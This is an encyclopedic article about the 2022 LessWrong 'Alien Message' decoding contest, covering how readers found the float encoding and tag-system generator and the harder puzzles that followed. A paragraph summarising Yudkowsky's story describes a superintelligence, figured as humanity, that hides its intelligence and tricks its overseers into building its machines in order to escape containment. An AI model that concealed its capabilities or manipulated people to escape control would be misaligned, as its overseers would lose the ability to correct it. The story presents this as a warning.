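# "Contest: An Alien Message", the 2022 LessWrong decoding puzzle

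## The story, the dispute and the rules of the contest

"Contest: An Alien Message" was a decoding puzzle on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. On 27 June 2022 a member posted an unlabelled binary file, presented it as a possible message from aliens, and asked readers to work out what process had produced it. Within two days, readers working together in the comments had written a short program that reproduced the file exactly.

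The organiser meant the puzzle as evidence in a dispute about how much a strong reasoner can learn from little data. The dispute goes back to *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and is best known for his warnings about artificial intelligence.

### Bits, encodings and the ideal reasoner

A bit is a choice between two possibilities, usually written as 0 or 1. Eight bits make a byte, which can take 2⁸ = 256 values. A binary file is a string of bytes, and to interpret it a reader needs to know the encoding, the rule for turning numbers, pictures or text into bits. Depending on the encoding, the byte 01000001 might stand for the number 65, the letter A or, in a picture, a dark shade of grey. Readers can usually identify the encoding from the ending of the file's name or a few standard bytes at its start, but the contest file had no such clues.

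Even a reader who has no idea of the encoding can look for regularity. If some patterns turn up more often than they would by chance, the data can be described more briefly than by listing them in full. In program induction, the solver looks for a short program that outputs the data. For example, a thousand terms of the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on fill many pages, but "start at 1 and keep doubling" fits on a line. *Challenge*, a harder puzzle that followed on the same forum, uses the term "program induction" for this kind of task. The program that actually produced a puzzle's file is called its generator.

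Solomonoff induction is the ideal version of the same activity. It considers every program that a computer could run and gives a program n bits long a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. As data arrive, it discards the programs whose output contradicts them, and the remaining programs predict what comes next, each in proportion to its weight. Simple explanations start with more weight, but a complicated one can still end up with the most if the data rule out the simpler ones. No machine can carry this out, because the list of programs is endless and no general method can tell which of them will run forever without producing anything further. Every real mind or computer is a bounded reasoner, with limited time and computing power, and much of the dispute over Yudkowsky's story is about how far such a reasoner falls short of the ideal.

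### The argument of the story

*That Alien Message* takes place in a world much like ours, except that the average IQ is 140 on our scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night some of the stars begin to change in brightness, one at a time, about a second apart. Each grows brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. The stars are scattered across the galaxy, yet the light from their changes arrives in perfect step at Earth and nowhere else. Humanity therefore receives a string of bits, each either bright or dim.

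The string repeats itself more than chance would predict. The second group of 32 bits differs from the first in only 7 places, whereas two random strings of bits would differ in about 16 and would match this closely about once in a thousand tries. Such repetition wastes space, so the data are not a compressed message. About five hours in, at the 16,385th bit, the message roughly starts over. Since 16,384 is 512 × 32, the data are most naturally read as a grid with rows of 512 cells, each holding 32 bits, or four bytes.

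People immediately think of a two-dimensional picture made by creatures who see four colours, but the statistics do not quite fit. In a picture on a symmetrical grid, the difference between two cells should grow with the straight-line distance between them, regardless of direction. Here, neighbouring cells in a row are more alike than neighbouring cells in a column.

The stars stop after about a month and a half, having transmitted 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte.

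After years of work, two theories survive. In one, the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, where three dimensions behave differently from the other two. In the other, it is a cellular automaton, a board of cells that update by a fixed rule. To guard against theories that just fit what everyone has already seen, the scientists show gifted students only the first 32 rows, let them form their own models, and check how well those models predict the remaining 224. Both theories do well on this test. There are also elaborate models tuned to the entire grid, which everyone regards as probably worthless.

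Ten years after the first grid, a second one arrives. Four of its cells, or 128 bits, are enough to show that it fits small movements of the objects in the 3+2-dimensional space and looks nothing like the next state of any leading automaton. Physicists start to write equations of motion. A third grid, ten years later, shows how the movements change, and the physicists have to revise their equations heavily. The fourth adds little, and the fifth, sixth and seventh look almost exactly as predicted. By then people have worked out a good part of the physics of another universe from a few still images and decades of thought.

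Yudkowsky then concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory evidence efficiently. People later argued about a more specific claim. Yudkowsky imagines connecting a webcam to a Bayesian superintelligence, a mind far beyond the human one that revises its probabilities correctly as evidence comes in. By the third frame of a falling apple, he writes, it would already have thought of general relativity. The theory might still rank below Newton's mechanics, but it would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". He adds that the superintelligence might guess the theory from the first frame, if that frame showed a blade of grass bent under its load.

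The third frame matters because it makes it possible to calculate acceleration, which a theory of gravity has to explain. Suppose the apple is at heights x₁, x₂ and x₃ in three frames at equal intervals. One frame gives a position, and two give a speed, x₂ − x₁. Three give two speeds, and the difference between them is the acceleration, x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁. The third grid in the story matters for the same reason.

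The claim is also more modest than its reputation, because considering a theory takes much less evidence than establishing it. No webcam could show the difference between Newton's and Einstein's predictions for a falling apple. Yudkowsky's point is about where hypotheses come from. He notes that Riemann had worked out the geometry before Einstein needed it, and that the physics of our universe "is not that complicated in an absolute sense". A sufficiently thorough search will reach a short enough theory early, whether or not the data yet favour it.

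This draws on Yudkowsky's answer to the objection that a finite amount of data can teach only a finite amount. He agrees but considers the limits generous, comparing them to the power of a supernova, which is bounded but far more than a flame-retardant jumpsuit can withstand. One more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. A redundant message carries no more information than its compressed form, and a bit uncorrelated with a quantity is no evidence about it. By the weights given above, a theory that takes n bits to write down needs roughly n bits of non-redundant evidence to overcome its initial disadvantage, and the first grid alone supplies four million bits before any discount for redundancy.

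This establishes that the limit on what can be inferred from evidence is high, but not how close a bounded reasoner can get to it. The story can only illustrate that, since Yudkowsky invented the 3+2-dimensional world its physicists discover. He was inclined to bet, though not at very extreme odds, that even a superintelligence would not come close to using its evidence efficiently.

At the end of the story, the senders prove to be slow and rather dim, and humanity concludes that it lives in a simulation on their computers. It hides its intelligence, learns their psychology, talks its way onto their version of the internet, and tricks someone there into mixing the chemicals for its first tiny machines. This takes half a billion years for humanity, but only three days for the senders, counted from when they began to speak to us. Humanity represents an artificial superintelligence, and the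 senders represent the people who thought they could contain it because it had so little information.

### The dispute of June 2022

On 10 June 2022 the LessWrong member DragonGod reopened the matter with a post titled "I No Longer Believe Intelligence to be 'Magical'". DragonGod had read much of the forum in 2017 and remembered Yudkowsky as having written that one frame of video, showing an apple as it fell, might be enough for a superintelligence to work out physics. DragonGod now considered this "somewhere between deeply magical and utter nonsense", arguing that nobody had shown that even a perfect Bayesian reasoner could identify Newtonian mechanics from such evidence, and that one frame might not contain enough bits to do so even in theory.

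DragonGod had misremembered the passage. A commenter quoted the actual text, which mentions a third frame and a "hypothesis under direct consideration", and DragonGod added a correction and an apology, leaving the old text up because people had already replied to it. DragonGod still disagreed with what Yudkowsky had written, but less strongly, since the real claim was weaker. *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, a post that reopened discussion of the story, reproduces a summary from the forum's wiki that also gets the number of frames wrong, with "one or two frames" being enough. The physics in that summary is less demanding too, since a large team of human experts arrives at something like Galileo's law of falling bodies rather than general relativity.

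Most of DragonGod's post was about the practical value of being cleverer. Its main example is an insurer who sells $1,000,000 of cover for $100,000. If the insurer is 90% sure that a customer will not make a claim, it expects to break even. At 99%, its expected profit rises by $90,000. Going to 99.9% adds only $9,000, and going to 99.99% adds $900. DragonGod took this as a sign that better prediction soon adds little profit. One reply compared the argument to giving a children's counting quiz to an average mathematics student and to Terence Tao, one of the strongest mathematicians alive, and concluding from their equal marks that mathematical skill hardly matters. The objection is a good one, because the insurance example fixes the question in advance, and much of the advantage of a better mind is that it can answer questions a weaker one cannot.

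Commenters, though, kept returning to the apple, and they split into two camps. One held that even the exaggerated version was only barely superhuman, since a patient programmer with a fast computer could notice that the bytes form a grid, try many simple models of what might have produced it, and keep improving whichever fitted best. The other replied that every step of this method tacitly relied on human knowledge. They argued that a reader might recover a file's structure, the regularity that lets one predict or compress it, without any access to its meaning, or what the data refer to in the world. They added that there could be too many possible encodings for any computer to search.

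One of the optimists suggested testing this by having someone supply an unlabelled file of more than a million bytes. Ordinary tools had to be able to compress the file to less than half its size but not to less than a tenth, so that it held both real structure and a fair amount of information. The optimist expected to be able to write a program that compressed the file better than a standard tool did, and from which a reader could learn how the data were organised, but did not expect to work out where the file had come from. The optimist was free to try this in mid-July, but another member supplied a file first.

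### The rules of the contest

The contest's organiser introduced the file with a short fictional story. In it, you are a professional cryptanalyst, and a friend at NASA emails you a binary file under the heading "What do you make of this?" You are not sure that aliens exist, and it would be odd for you to be the one asked to decode their message. But April Fools' Day was months ago and your friend is not much of a prankster, so you download the file.

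The file was 16,760 bytes, about a thirtieth the size of the first grid in Yudkowsky's story. Readers could share their findings in the comments without spoiler tags, because the organiser had set the puzzle for the whole community to solve together. They had about two weeks, until Tuesday 12 July, when the organiser would publish the code that had generated the message.

To win, the community had to describe in full the process that generated the file, ideally with a short program, though a sufficiently precise description in words was enough. This is program induction, and its great advantage is that anyone can check an answer by running the proposed program and comparing its output with the file byte by byte. Solvers only had to find the file's structure, whereas the physicists in the story had to find out what their grids were pictures of.

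The organiser explicitly intended the contest to provide "some experimental evidence" on whether people could use a few frames of video to work out the physics of the world one level up, as they do in the story. It was not meant to test the story's idea that our universe is a simulation. The organiser allowed that Solomonoff induction might manage the task easily, but asked whether bounded agents "really stand a chance".

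The contest could provide stronger evidence if the readers succeeded than if they failed, because failure would have shown little about what a much stronger mind could do. If a loose group of volunteers succeeded in their spare time, that would support Yudkowsky's position, but only to the extent that the file was a fair sample of the data people had been arguing about.

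## From the binary file to the program that made it

The organiser, who posts on LessWrong as DaemonicSigil, gave readers only the file, so they began with tests that work on any string of bytes and pooled their findings in the comments under *Contest: An Alien Message*. One reader compressed the file with zip, which gives short codes to common bytes and replaces repeated strings with references to earlier copies. The result was 59.47% of the original size, a little under 10,000 bytes. Random bytes do not shrink, so the file had some structure. It was harder to compress than the test file proposed in the earlier dispute, which ordinary tools were supposed to cut to less than half. Another reader gave the file a .txt ending and ran the resulting gibberish through a translator, which produced amusing English.

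### A pattern every 64 bits

Cutting the file into rows of equal length and looking down the columns was more useful. The columns line up when each row is eight bytes, or 64 bits, long. The first six bytes of a row often repeat exactly in the next row, especially near the start of the file. A bit matches the one 64 places earlier 68% of the time, compared with 55% for the one just before it. Multiples of 64 made little difference, so there was no sign of a larger grid like the one in Yudkowsky's story.

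The last six bits of each block were always identical, either 000000 or 111111, and the bit before them was always the opposite, so these seven bits carried only one bit of information. The reader who noticed this suggested that the pattern came from the rule of a cellular automaton, or that the aliens had added six redundant bits to help the recipients find the 64-bit unit. Both guesses were reasonable given the backstory.

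The real cause was the double-precision float, the standard 64-bit computer format for a number with a fractional part. It is a binary version of scientific notation, with one bit for the sign, 11 for the exponent and 52 for the fraction. If these three parts, read as whole numbers, are s, E and F, the value is

(−1)^s × 2^(E − 1023) × (1 + F/2⁵²).

For a number whose size is between 1 and 2, E is 1023, or 01111111111 in binary. For a number between 2 and 4, E is 1024, or 10000000000. Every digit flips at once, as on a car's odometer when it goes from 0999 to 1000. Most personal computers store the bytes of a float in reverse order, which puts the sign and the top seven bits of the exponent in the last byte of the block. In the whole file, that byte takes only four values:

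| Last byte | Sign bit | Top seven exponent bits | The number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 0 | 0111111 | positive, below 2 |
| 64 | 0 | 1000000 | positive, 2 or more |
| 191 | 1 | 0111111 | negative, size below 2 |
| 192 | 1 | 1000000 | negative, size 2 or more |

The pattern holds only because every number in the file has an absolute value of at least 2⁻¹⁵ (about 0.00003) and less than 2¹⁷ (131,072). The "redundant" bits recorded only whether a number's absolute value was at least 2, which turned out to be the cutoff in the generator's rule.

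The bit just before those seven differed from its counterpart in the neighbouring block 66% of the time, far more often than most bits did. This is the sign bit, and it flips so often because the generator mostly writes numbers in threes, in the pattern q, w, −w. The sign always changes from w to −w, and it changes about half the time from q to w and from −w to the next q, so overall it changes about two-thirds of the time.

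The same reader also saw "some weird kind of symmetry" between the eighth bit from the end of a block, which changed unusually often, and the eighth from the start, which changed unusually rarely, only 23% of the time. The symmetry was a coincidence. Because the bytes are in reverse order, the eighth bit from the start is the last binary digit of the fraction. It probably changes so rarely because subtracting two numbers of similar size cancels their leading digits and leaves zeros at the end.

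### From blocks to numbers

A reader called gjm identified the blocks as floats. Read this way, the 16,760 bytes give 2,095 numbers of 8 bytes each, all between −4 and 4.2. This was strong evidence, since the format covers sizes from about 10⁻³⁰⁸ to 10³⁰⁸. All 2,095 blocks also end in one of the four bytes in the table, which only one random block in 64 would do.

The first number is easy to decode by hand. Its eight bytes are cd cc cc cc cc cc f4 3f in base 16, where each digit stands for four bits and the letters a to f stand for 10 to 15. In the proper order they are

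3f f4 cc cc cc cc cc cd.

The first three digits, 3ff, are 0011 1111 1111 in binary. The leading 0 is the sign, so the number is positive. The other eleven bits make 1023, so the power of two is 2⁰ = 1. The remaining thirteen digits, 4cccccccccccd, give the fraction:

4/16 + 12/16² + 12/16³ + … = 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.3.

The number is 1.3. The final c is rounded up to d because 0.3 has no exact binary form, just as a third has no exact decimal one.

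The next five numbers are 2.1, −0.5, 0.65, 1.05 and 0.675, and the two after that are −1.15 and 1.15. The fifteenth number, 1.64078125, is the first with more than five decimal places. A wrong guess about the encoding would be very unlikely to produce numbers this tidy. DaemonicSigil later suspected that the backstory had led many people to reject the float hypothesis despite the evidence. Some who accepted the hypothesis complained that the encoding was too ordinary.

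Decoding the numbers also explained why the early blocks looked so repetitive. The byte 102 (66 in base 16) recurs near the start because the binary fraction of 1.15 repeats, and −1.15, 2.3 and −2.3, all among the first fourteen numbers, have the same fraction.

### Patterns between neighbours

When a reader wrote the first numbers as fractions, such as 13/10, 27/40 and 10501/6400, every denominator was a product of 2s and 5s. One would expect this from a process that starts with short decimals and then only adds, subtracts, multiplies and halves. Repeated division by 3, say, would soon have produced other denominators. The reader also pointed out that 13 and 21 are Fibonacci numbers, but this did not help, because 1.3 and 2.1 were just two of the organiser's starting values.

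The opposite pairs were a better clue. gjm described the arrangement as a, −a, b, c, −c, d, which fits the run −1.15, 1.15, 1.70875, 0.375, −0.375, −0.3225. gjm had also applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence into slow and fast waves, and found the fast waves stronger than they would be in random numbers. Opposite neighbours strengthen the fast waves because they make the sequence swing back and forth. DaemonicSigil later credited gjm and another reader, Rafael Harth, with noticing several of these local relationships.

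One reader took every opposite pair, called its first member w and the number just before it q, and plotted the two against each other. All the points fell inside a wedge with the boundary

|w| ≤ 2.5 − 0.5q.

The plot did not show where the wedge came from, but the generator's rule explains it. The generator takes two numbers x and y, neither larger than 2 in size, and writes q = xy + 1, w = x − y and −w. Substituting these gives

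2.5 − 0.5q − w = 2 − xy/2 − x + y = ½(2 − x)(2 + y).

Since x is at most 2 and y is at least −2, neither bracket can be negative, so w is at most 2.5 − 0.5q. Swapping x and y leaves q unchanged and turns w into −w, so the same limit holds for −w. The swap also explains why the plot looked roughly symmetric about the horizontal axis. On the boundary, x or y has reached 2 or −2, so the edges of the wedge came from the generator's cutoff. At other times the generator halves a whole group of three, which moves its point toward the centre and keeps it within the boundary.

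### Patterns across the file

The generator makes the three numbers from x and y, which come from much earlier in the file. DaemonicSigil had expected this distance to make the puzzle fairly tricky.

Readers found the distant connections by comparing every block with every other. One reader counted the bits that differed between each pair of blocks (the Hamming distance). Pairs with few differences clustered along straight lines, and along each line the ratio of their positions was close to a power of 2/e (about 0.736). Another reader looked for pairs of numbers with a simple ratio between them and found that many numbers were related to one about 73% as far into the file, though the percentage varied slightly. In these pairs, one number was the other multiplied by ½, −½, 2 or −2. DaemonicSigil credited blf with spotting some of this distant structure early.

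All of this follows from the kind of process that made the file, a tag system. A tag system repeatedly takes items from the front of a queue and adds new items, computed from them, to the back. Usually the items are symbols from a fixed alphabet, and each step removes the same number of them. DaemonicSigil's version used numbers and removed either one or two at a time. The file lists, in order, every number that passed through the queue, including the starting values.

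The generator ran for 1,000 steps. Each step either takes one number and writes one, or takes two and writes three. If t is the number of steps that take two, the length of the file is

3 + (1,000 − t) + 3t = 2,095,

where the 3 at the front stands for the starting values. This makes t = 546, and the other 454 steps took one number each. The generator therefore consumed 454 + 2 × 546 = 1,546 numbers while the file grew to 2,095, and 1,546/2,095 is 0.738. By the end, it was reading numbers from about 74% of the way into the file and writing new ones 549 places further on.

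The ratio stays fairly steady because the mixture of steps does. If the generator had only halved numbers, the queue would never have grown and the ratio would have approached 1. If it had always taken two numbers, the ratio would have approached two thirds. The actual mixture puts the ratio between these values. The line wiggled because the ratio drifts a little whenever one kind of step becomes more common for a while. The rule does not involve e, so the closeness to 2/e was a coincidence, and even the reader who proposed the connection was not completely convinced by it.

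The higher powers appear because each number's parent usually has a parent of its own. A number's parent is about 74% as far into the file, its grandparent about 0.74² or 54% as far, and so on. The reader who compared the bits could see these lines up to the eighth power. Blocks can stay similar over that many generations because doubling or halving a float changes only its exponent, and changing its sign alters one bit.

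For example, the seventh and eighth numbers are −1.15 and 1.15. The generator subtracts each from the other, giving −2.3 and 2.3 as the thirteenth and fourteenth numbers. Both are too large in magnitude for the cutoff, so the generator later halves them, and −1.15 and 1.15 reappear as the twenty-first and twenty-second numbers. It then processes them as a pair again, and the cycle continues.

### harfe's program

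Two days after the contest began, a reader called harfe posted the complete solution, 17 lines of Python that reproduced the file. harfe had not read all the other comments, but wrote that treating the data as 64-bit floats had saved a lot of time and that gjm's pattern a, −a, b, c, −c, d had been "an inspiration". harfe first noticed that some of the first few numbers were half of an earlier one, then experimented further and found that a later number could also be xy + 1 or x − y for some earlier neighbours x and y.

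The rule is as follows. Look at the two numbers at the front of the queue. If either is larger than 2 in size, remove only the first and write half of it at the back. Otherwise remove both and write xy + 1, x − y and y − x. Starting from 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5, four steps produce the first eleven numbers:

| Front two numbers | Removed | Written at the back |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3, 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.65 |
| 2.1, −0.5 | 2.1 | 1.05 |
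| −0.5, 0.65 | both | 0.675, −1.15, 1.15 |
| 1.05, 0.675 | both | 1.70875, 0.375, −0.375 |

In the first step, the generator halves 1.3 even though it is below the cutoff, because the next number, 2.1, is above it. DaemonicSigil's summary in words mentioned only halving a number that is itself larger than 2. Anyone who followed that summary literally would combine 1.3 with 2.1 and get 3.73 as the fourth number, where the file has 0.65. The data alone show that the second number matters too, because the generator halves 1.3 but later combines the larger 1.70875 with 0.375.

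To check the result, harfe computed the SHA-1 hash of both files. SHA-1 is a standard procedure that turns a file of any length into a 160-bit fingerprint, and changing even one bit of the file gives a completely different fingerprint. Both files gave

70d32ee20ffa21e39acf04490f562552e11c6ab7.

The chance that two different files would have the same SHA-1 hash by accident is about one in 2¹⁶⁰, or roughly one in 10⁴⁸. People have constructed pairs of files with the same hash, but only by designing both files, and harfe was not involved in making the original.

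An exact match also means that the program reproduces every rounding error. The twelfth number, for example, is −0.3225 in decimal. The float closest to that value begins with the byte a4 in the file's reversed order, but the block in the file begins with a0, because the generator multiplied −1.15 by 1.15, rounding the product, and then added 1. A program that stored the correct decimals would have got this byte wrong.

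harfe's program is not quite the organiser's. It stops at 2,095 numbers, where the original stops after 1,000 steps, and it would combine a number of exactly 2 with its neighbour, where the original would halve it. That case evidently never arose, so the file could not have shown which version was right. harfe's version takes up roughly 500 characters, against nearly 10,000 bytes for the zipped file.

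Many of the ideas in the post's nearly 100 comments turned out not to be needed. The work on distant patterns was correct and, with more time, might have led to the tag system by another route, but harfe mentions only two earlier findings that helped, the float encoding and the opposite pairs. Both came at least partly from gjm, and harfe found the remaining relationships in the first couple of dozen numbers or fewer, where parents and children are still close together.

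## What made the puzzle easy, and the harder ones that followed

harfe could work out the rule from so few numbers because the file used a format that every computer can read and recorded the whole process from its starting values. Most of the complaints were about the format. A member called anonymousaisafety, who had been on the sceptical side of the June dispute, wrote under *Contest* of being delighted that someone had set a challenge but disappointed by its "trivial encoding". The sceptics had been arguing about arbitrary binary files and had expressly left trivial encodings out of it. Aliens who want us to read their message, like those in Yudkowsky's story, have a reason to make it readable, but most files have no such sender.

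### The organiser's reply

DaemonicSigil offered two excuses within the fiction. The aliens might have sent a continuous signal, such as small shifts in a pulsar's frequency, and NASA might have stored its measurements as floats. More probably, the friend at NASA was playing a prank after all. A reader objected that if NASA had chosen the format, it made no sense to release the file without naming the format.

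The practical reasons for using floats were better. DaemonicSigil meant the tag system to be the challenge and didn't think of the encoding as an interesting part of it. Floats also made an answer easy to check. A computer has to round most of the products it calculates, and two programs that round differently soon disagree in the last digits. With a custom number format, a solver who had found the right rule might still have needed a table of small corrections to reproduce the file. Most computers round floats in the same way, so harfe's program didn't need one.

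DaemonicSigil still regretted the choice, and would next time look for a more alien way to write the data, probably with a discrete system that never needs rounding. It also seemed a little unfair that the backstory had led many readers to reject the float hypothesis. Solvers are right to treat the story as evidence, and here it was misleading. A reader who ignored the aliens and asked what a hobbyist's program would most likely write to disk had an advantage that nobody could have with a real alien message.

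The complete record helped at least as much. DaemonicSigil advised later setters to leave some of the program's data out of the message, so that solvers would see only measurements from a much larger system. In the original file, solvers could find the parents of every number after the first three. If the file had contained only every tenth number, most of the parents would have been missing, and harfe could not have found the rule by comparing early neighbours.

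The rest of the advice was to use weirder encodings and a somewhat trickier program, without making the task pointlessly difficult. A setter could defeat everyone by generating the file with a cryptographic pseudorandom number generator. Such a generator is a short program, so the file would have a very simple explanation, but no one would ever find it because nobody can feasibly tell the output from coin tosses.

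### A short program that nobody found

A much harder puzzle appeared on 28 June, less than two days after the contest opened. In *Challenge*, a member called kman posted a new binary file and asked for a short program that would generate it. kman gave the hints that the original script was about as long and complex as the solution to the first puzzle and that, apart from writing the file, it used only integer arithmetic, logic, loops and arrays. But the script took nearly ten minutes to run on kman's laptop, long enough for billions of elementary operations, whereas DaemonicSigil's generator stopped after 1,000 steps.

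The two generators are about equally long, so Solomonoff induction would give them similar starting weights, but they are very different for a bounded reasoner. kman thought the first puzzle had been too easy because the numbers were easy to pick out and each was a simple function of one or two earlier ones. When a program does a lot of computation between visible outputs, there may be no such simple relation to notice. Testing a guess is also slow. kman recommended a compiled language, which might run a hundred times faster than Python, and doubted that Python's fast numerical libraries would help, since they suit very regular calculations and this was not one.

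kman wrote "I'd be shocked if anyone solved this one", and explained that part of the point was to show how hard it is for people to induce even fairly simple programs. None of the seven comments under the post contains a solution, but none describes a serious attempt either, so the silence is weak evidence for kman's view. One reader suspected that many people had used up their effort and interest on the first puzzle, and suggested a monthly series instead. kman considered reposting the puzzle in August, or replacing it with an easier one.

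Commenters then discussed how to design a better puzzle. One wanted an ordinary picture encoded in unfamiliar ways, with unusual colour coordinates, a strange pixel order, an invented number format, an uncommon compression method and some arbitrary bytes at the front. Another replied that puzzles should avoid arbitrary bytes. Their main rule was that every layer of the encoding should have "some clearly recognizable artifact / regularity", such as evenly sized blocks or checksums, so that solvers can tell when they have removed a layer correctly.

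Suppose a file has ten layers and solvers can think of 20 possibilities for each. They need at most 200 tries if they can confirm each layer separately, but may need 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, if nothing looks right until all ten are correct.

The commenter also considered the rule realistic. Senders of a deliberate message want it to be understood, and even an accidental transmission would probably follow the senders' own standards, with headers and blocks that help their engineers find faults. The message's strangeness should come from the aliens' bodies and history. They might not rely on sight, or their computers might work in base three. They would have no reason to reduce colour to red, green and blue, a scheme that suits human eyes but discards much of what light reveals about a material.

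### The conditions for a fair file

On 24 July anonymousaisafety posted *Eavesdropping on Aliens*, a puzzle that followed much of this advice. It was a reply to faul_sname, the optimist who had proposed a test file in June. The file had to be over 1,000,000 bytes and compress to under 50% of its size with a simple tool such as gzip, but not to under 10% with any well-known tool. The proposal also ruled out tricks, such as joining 250,000 random bytes to 750,000 zeros. The zeros would shrink to almost nothing and the random bytes would not shrink at all, so that file would meet the limits by compressing to about 25%, yet there would be almost nothing to learn from it. DaemonicSigil's file had been far too small to qualify, and zip had not shrunk it enough.

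faul_sname had made two predictions about a file that met the conditions. The first was that, given time, faul_sname could write a decompressor and a payload (the compressed data) that together were smaller than the gzipped file. The second was that people could learn a good deal about the file's structure by reading the decompressor.

faul_sname also made a bolder prediction about a prize for compressing simulated sensor data from a universe with different physical laws. The prediction was that the winning programs would contain a model of the scene, a process for rendering it as sensor data and a table of corrections, and would look less like general-purpose compressors.

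In *All of anonymousaisafety's Comments + Replies*, anonymousaisafety had also asked faul_sname whether such a test was about files that someone had built to be decoded or files with any layout. faul_sname wanted the layout of the data to follow the process of recording it as closely as possible, but did not require a helpful sender. faul_sname also accepted an unconventional format if nobody had deliberately obscured it.

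In the new backstory, an alien technician upgrades a radio transmitter that serves a space dock, forgets to turn the power down, and sends a routine file into deep space. Hundreds of years later, astronomers on Earth record all 16,800,688 bits. Their funding runs out, so an intern packs the bits into bytes and puts them online. The post included the intern's code, so readers knew exactly what humans had done to the data.

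### Decoding the transmission

A reader called Mateon1 found the puzzle on the forum's front page without having read the dispute behind it. A strong general-purpose compressor, zpaq, cut the file from 2,100,086 bytes to 846,149. Mateon1 then undid the intern's packing and saw that the bits mostly fell into groups of seven.

Mateon1 next opened the groups in an image editor as if each were one grey pixel. At 4,000 pixels wide and 600 high, they looked like a very noisy picture with large flat areas. Splitting them up by taking every fourth group gave four pictures of 1,000 by 600, one of which clearly showed a crystal of bismuth, a metal that forms stepped, rainbow-coloured crystals. This had taken about an hour and a half.

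The pixels also had a fine chequered pattern, which Mateon1 recognised from digital cameras. Most cameras have a grid of colour filters over the sensor, called a Bayer filter, so each pixel measures only red, green or blue. Software then fills in the other two colours from neighbouring pixels. Mateon1 did the same and got a colour picture, which a reverse image search identified as a stock photograph.

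The exact format took longer. Mateon1 had taken one bit in each group for a plus or minus sign, but it was a parity bit, which the sender sets so that the number of 1s in the group is even. If a single bit flips in transit, the count becomes odd and the receiver notices the error. Mateon1 had been counting groups from the very start of the file, where there is a prelude of 78 bits. Since 78 is one more than a multiple of seven, every group was one bit out of place. The correct layout accounts for every bit:

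| Part of the transmission | Bits |
|---|---|
| Prelude | 78 |
| 37 groups with odd parity | 259 |
| 50 groups with even parity | 350 |
| 600,000 pixels, four groups each | 16,800,000 |
| A final zero | 1 |
| Total | 16,800,688 |

The prelude lets a receiver synchronise its clock. The setter had reversed the parity in part of the header so that a receiver could distinguish a real header from picture data that happened to resemble one. Each group carries six bits of data, so the four groups of a pixel make a 24-bit number. By the next morning, Mateon1 had also found how the setter had produced those numbers:

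value = 65,793 × brightness + noise.

The brightness is a whole number from 0 to 255, taken from one colour of the photograph, and the noise is a random whole number from 0 to 1,676. Results are capped at 2²⁴ − 1, the largest 24-bit number. The multiplier, 65,793, is 2¹⁶ + 2⁸ + 1, so multiplying by it repeats the brightness's eight bits three times. Full brightness gives 255 × 65,793, which is exactly 2²⁴ − 1, so the cap removes any noise. This explains the flat areas, because 252,525 of the 600,000 pixels (42%) were at full brightness.

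The noise is much smaller than one brightness step (65,793), so the brightness and noise are easy to separate. For example, dividing a value of 6,579,800 by 65,793 gives 100 with a remainder of 500, so the brightness is 100 and the noise is 500.

faul_sname arrived later and worked on the file before reading Mateon1's answer. This attempt treated the picture as a grid of 500 by 600 cells with 56 bits each, starting one bit too early. Each cell was really a pair of neighbouring pixels, a natural unit to find because the colour filters alternate along a row. Within each cell, faul_sname saw clear structure at bits 1 to 4 and 10 to 13, and again 28 places later. Counting from zero, these are the leading four bits of the first two copies of the brightness in each pixel. The noise had scrambled most of the third copy. faul_sname, too, eventually identified the picture and its source.

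### What the compression results showed

Compression was supposed to measure how well people understood the file. Mateon1's results put a limit on how much it could measure here:

| Method | Size in bytes |
|---|---|
| zpaq on the original file | 846,149 |
| cmix, a slower general compressor, on the original file | 760,584 |
| Best general compressor after rearranging the data | 713,248 |
| Purpose-built compressor, without the headers | 712,439 |

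The noise accounts for 465,255 bytes, about 65% of the best result. Each of the 347,475 pixels below full brightness has one of 1,677 equally likely noise values. Recording which one takes log₂ 1,677, or about 10.7 bits, and understanding bismuth or cameras cannot reduce that.

Mateon1 thought of a way to compress the noise. Most programming languages produce random numbers with a simple formula, so a solver who identified the formula and its starting value could regenerate all the noise from a few bytes. Mateon1 conceded that this would not be in the spirit of the challenge, since it would reveal something about the setter's computer rather than the aliens' sensor.

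Excluding the noise, cmix compressed the data to about 295,000 bytes, and Mateon1 used knowledge of the format to reduce that to about 247,000, a saving of 16%. Nearly all of the saving came from rearranging the data for a general compressor. The purpose-built compressor saved only another 809 bytes, and including the headers it left out would have offset some of that. Removing only the parity bits and headers had made zpaq's output slightly larger, at 850,650 bytes.

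The prediction about size therefore held, and anonymousaisafety called it "obviously met". Using an earlier estimate of 741,809 bytes for the payload, the setter calculated that a solver had about 400,000 bytes left for the decompressor, which is ample. (This implies a gzipped size of roughly 1.14 million bytes, so the file may have narrowly missed the 50% condition.) But the prediction was a weaker test than it seemed, because by the same calculation zpaq left about 300,000 bytes for a decompressor before anyone knew what the file contained. Also, Mateon1 was the one who succeeded, while faul_sname had not managed to beat gzip.

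The prediction about structure held only in a weak sense. Mateon1 said a decompressor would contain useful information about the file format but no useful representation of the bismuth. The stronger prediction, that the best program would model the scene and render it, was wrong for this file. Mateon1 thought a three-dimensional model might save more bytes than it took up if there were dozens or hundreds of photographs from different angles, but not with only one.

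After seeing Mateon1's work, faul_sname withdrew the claim that they could probably beat the best general compressors in a reasonable time. The photograph was blurred, and its owner had saved it as a JPEG, a format that discards detail people are unlikely to notice. Methods for reversing blur work poorly on images that have lost such detail. faul_sname still thought the picture was a good choice. The colours of bismuth come from light waves interfering in a thin layer of oxide, so a physicist might learn more about a universe's laws from this picture than from one of a falling apple.

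The puzzle's setter, anonymousaisafety, had expected solvers to work out the transmission format before they could see anything. The setter called it a "crucial mistake" not to foresee that solvers could use the wrong number of bits, skip most of the data and still find a picture. Once they had the picture, the hard part was over. Mateon1 disagreed that this was a flaw and thought it was good that people could learn something from a wrong reading of the data. This is also desirable under the commenter's rule about layers.

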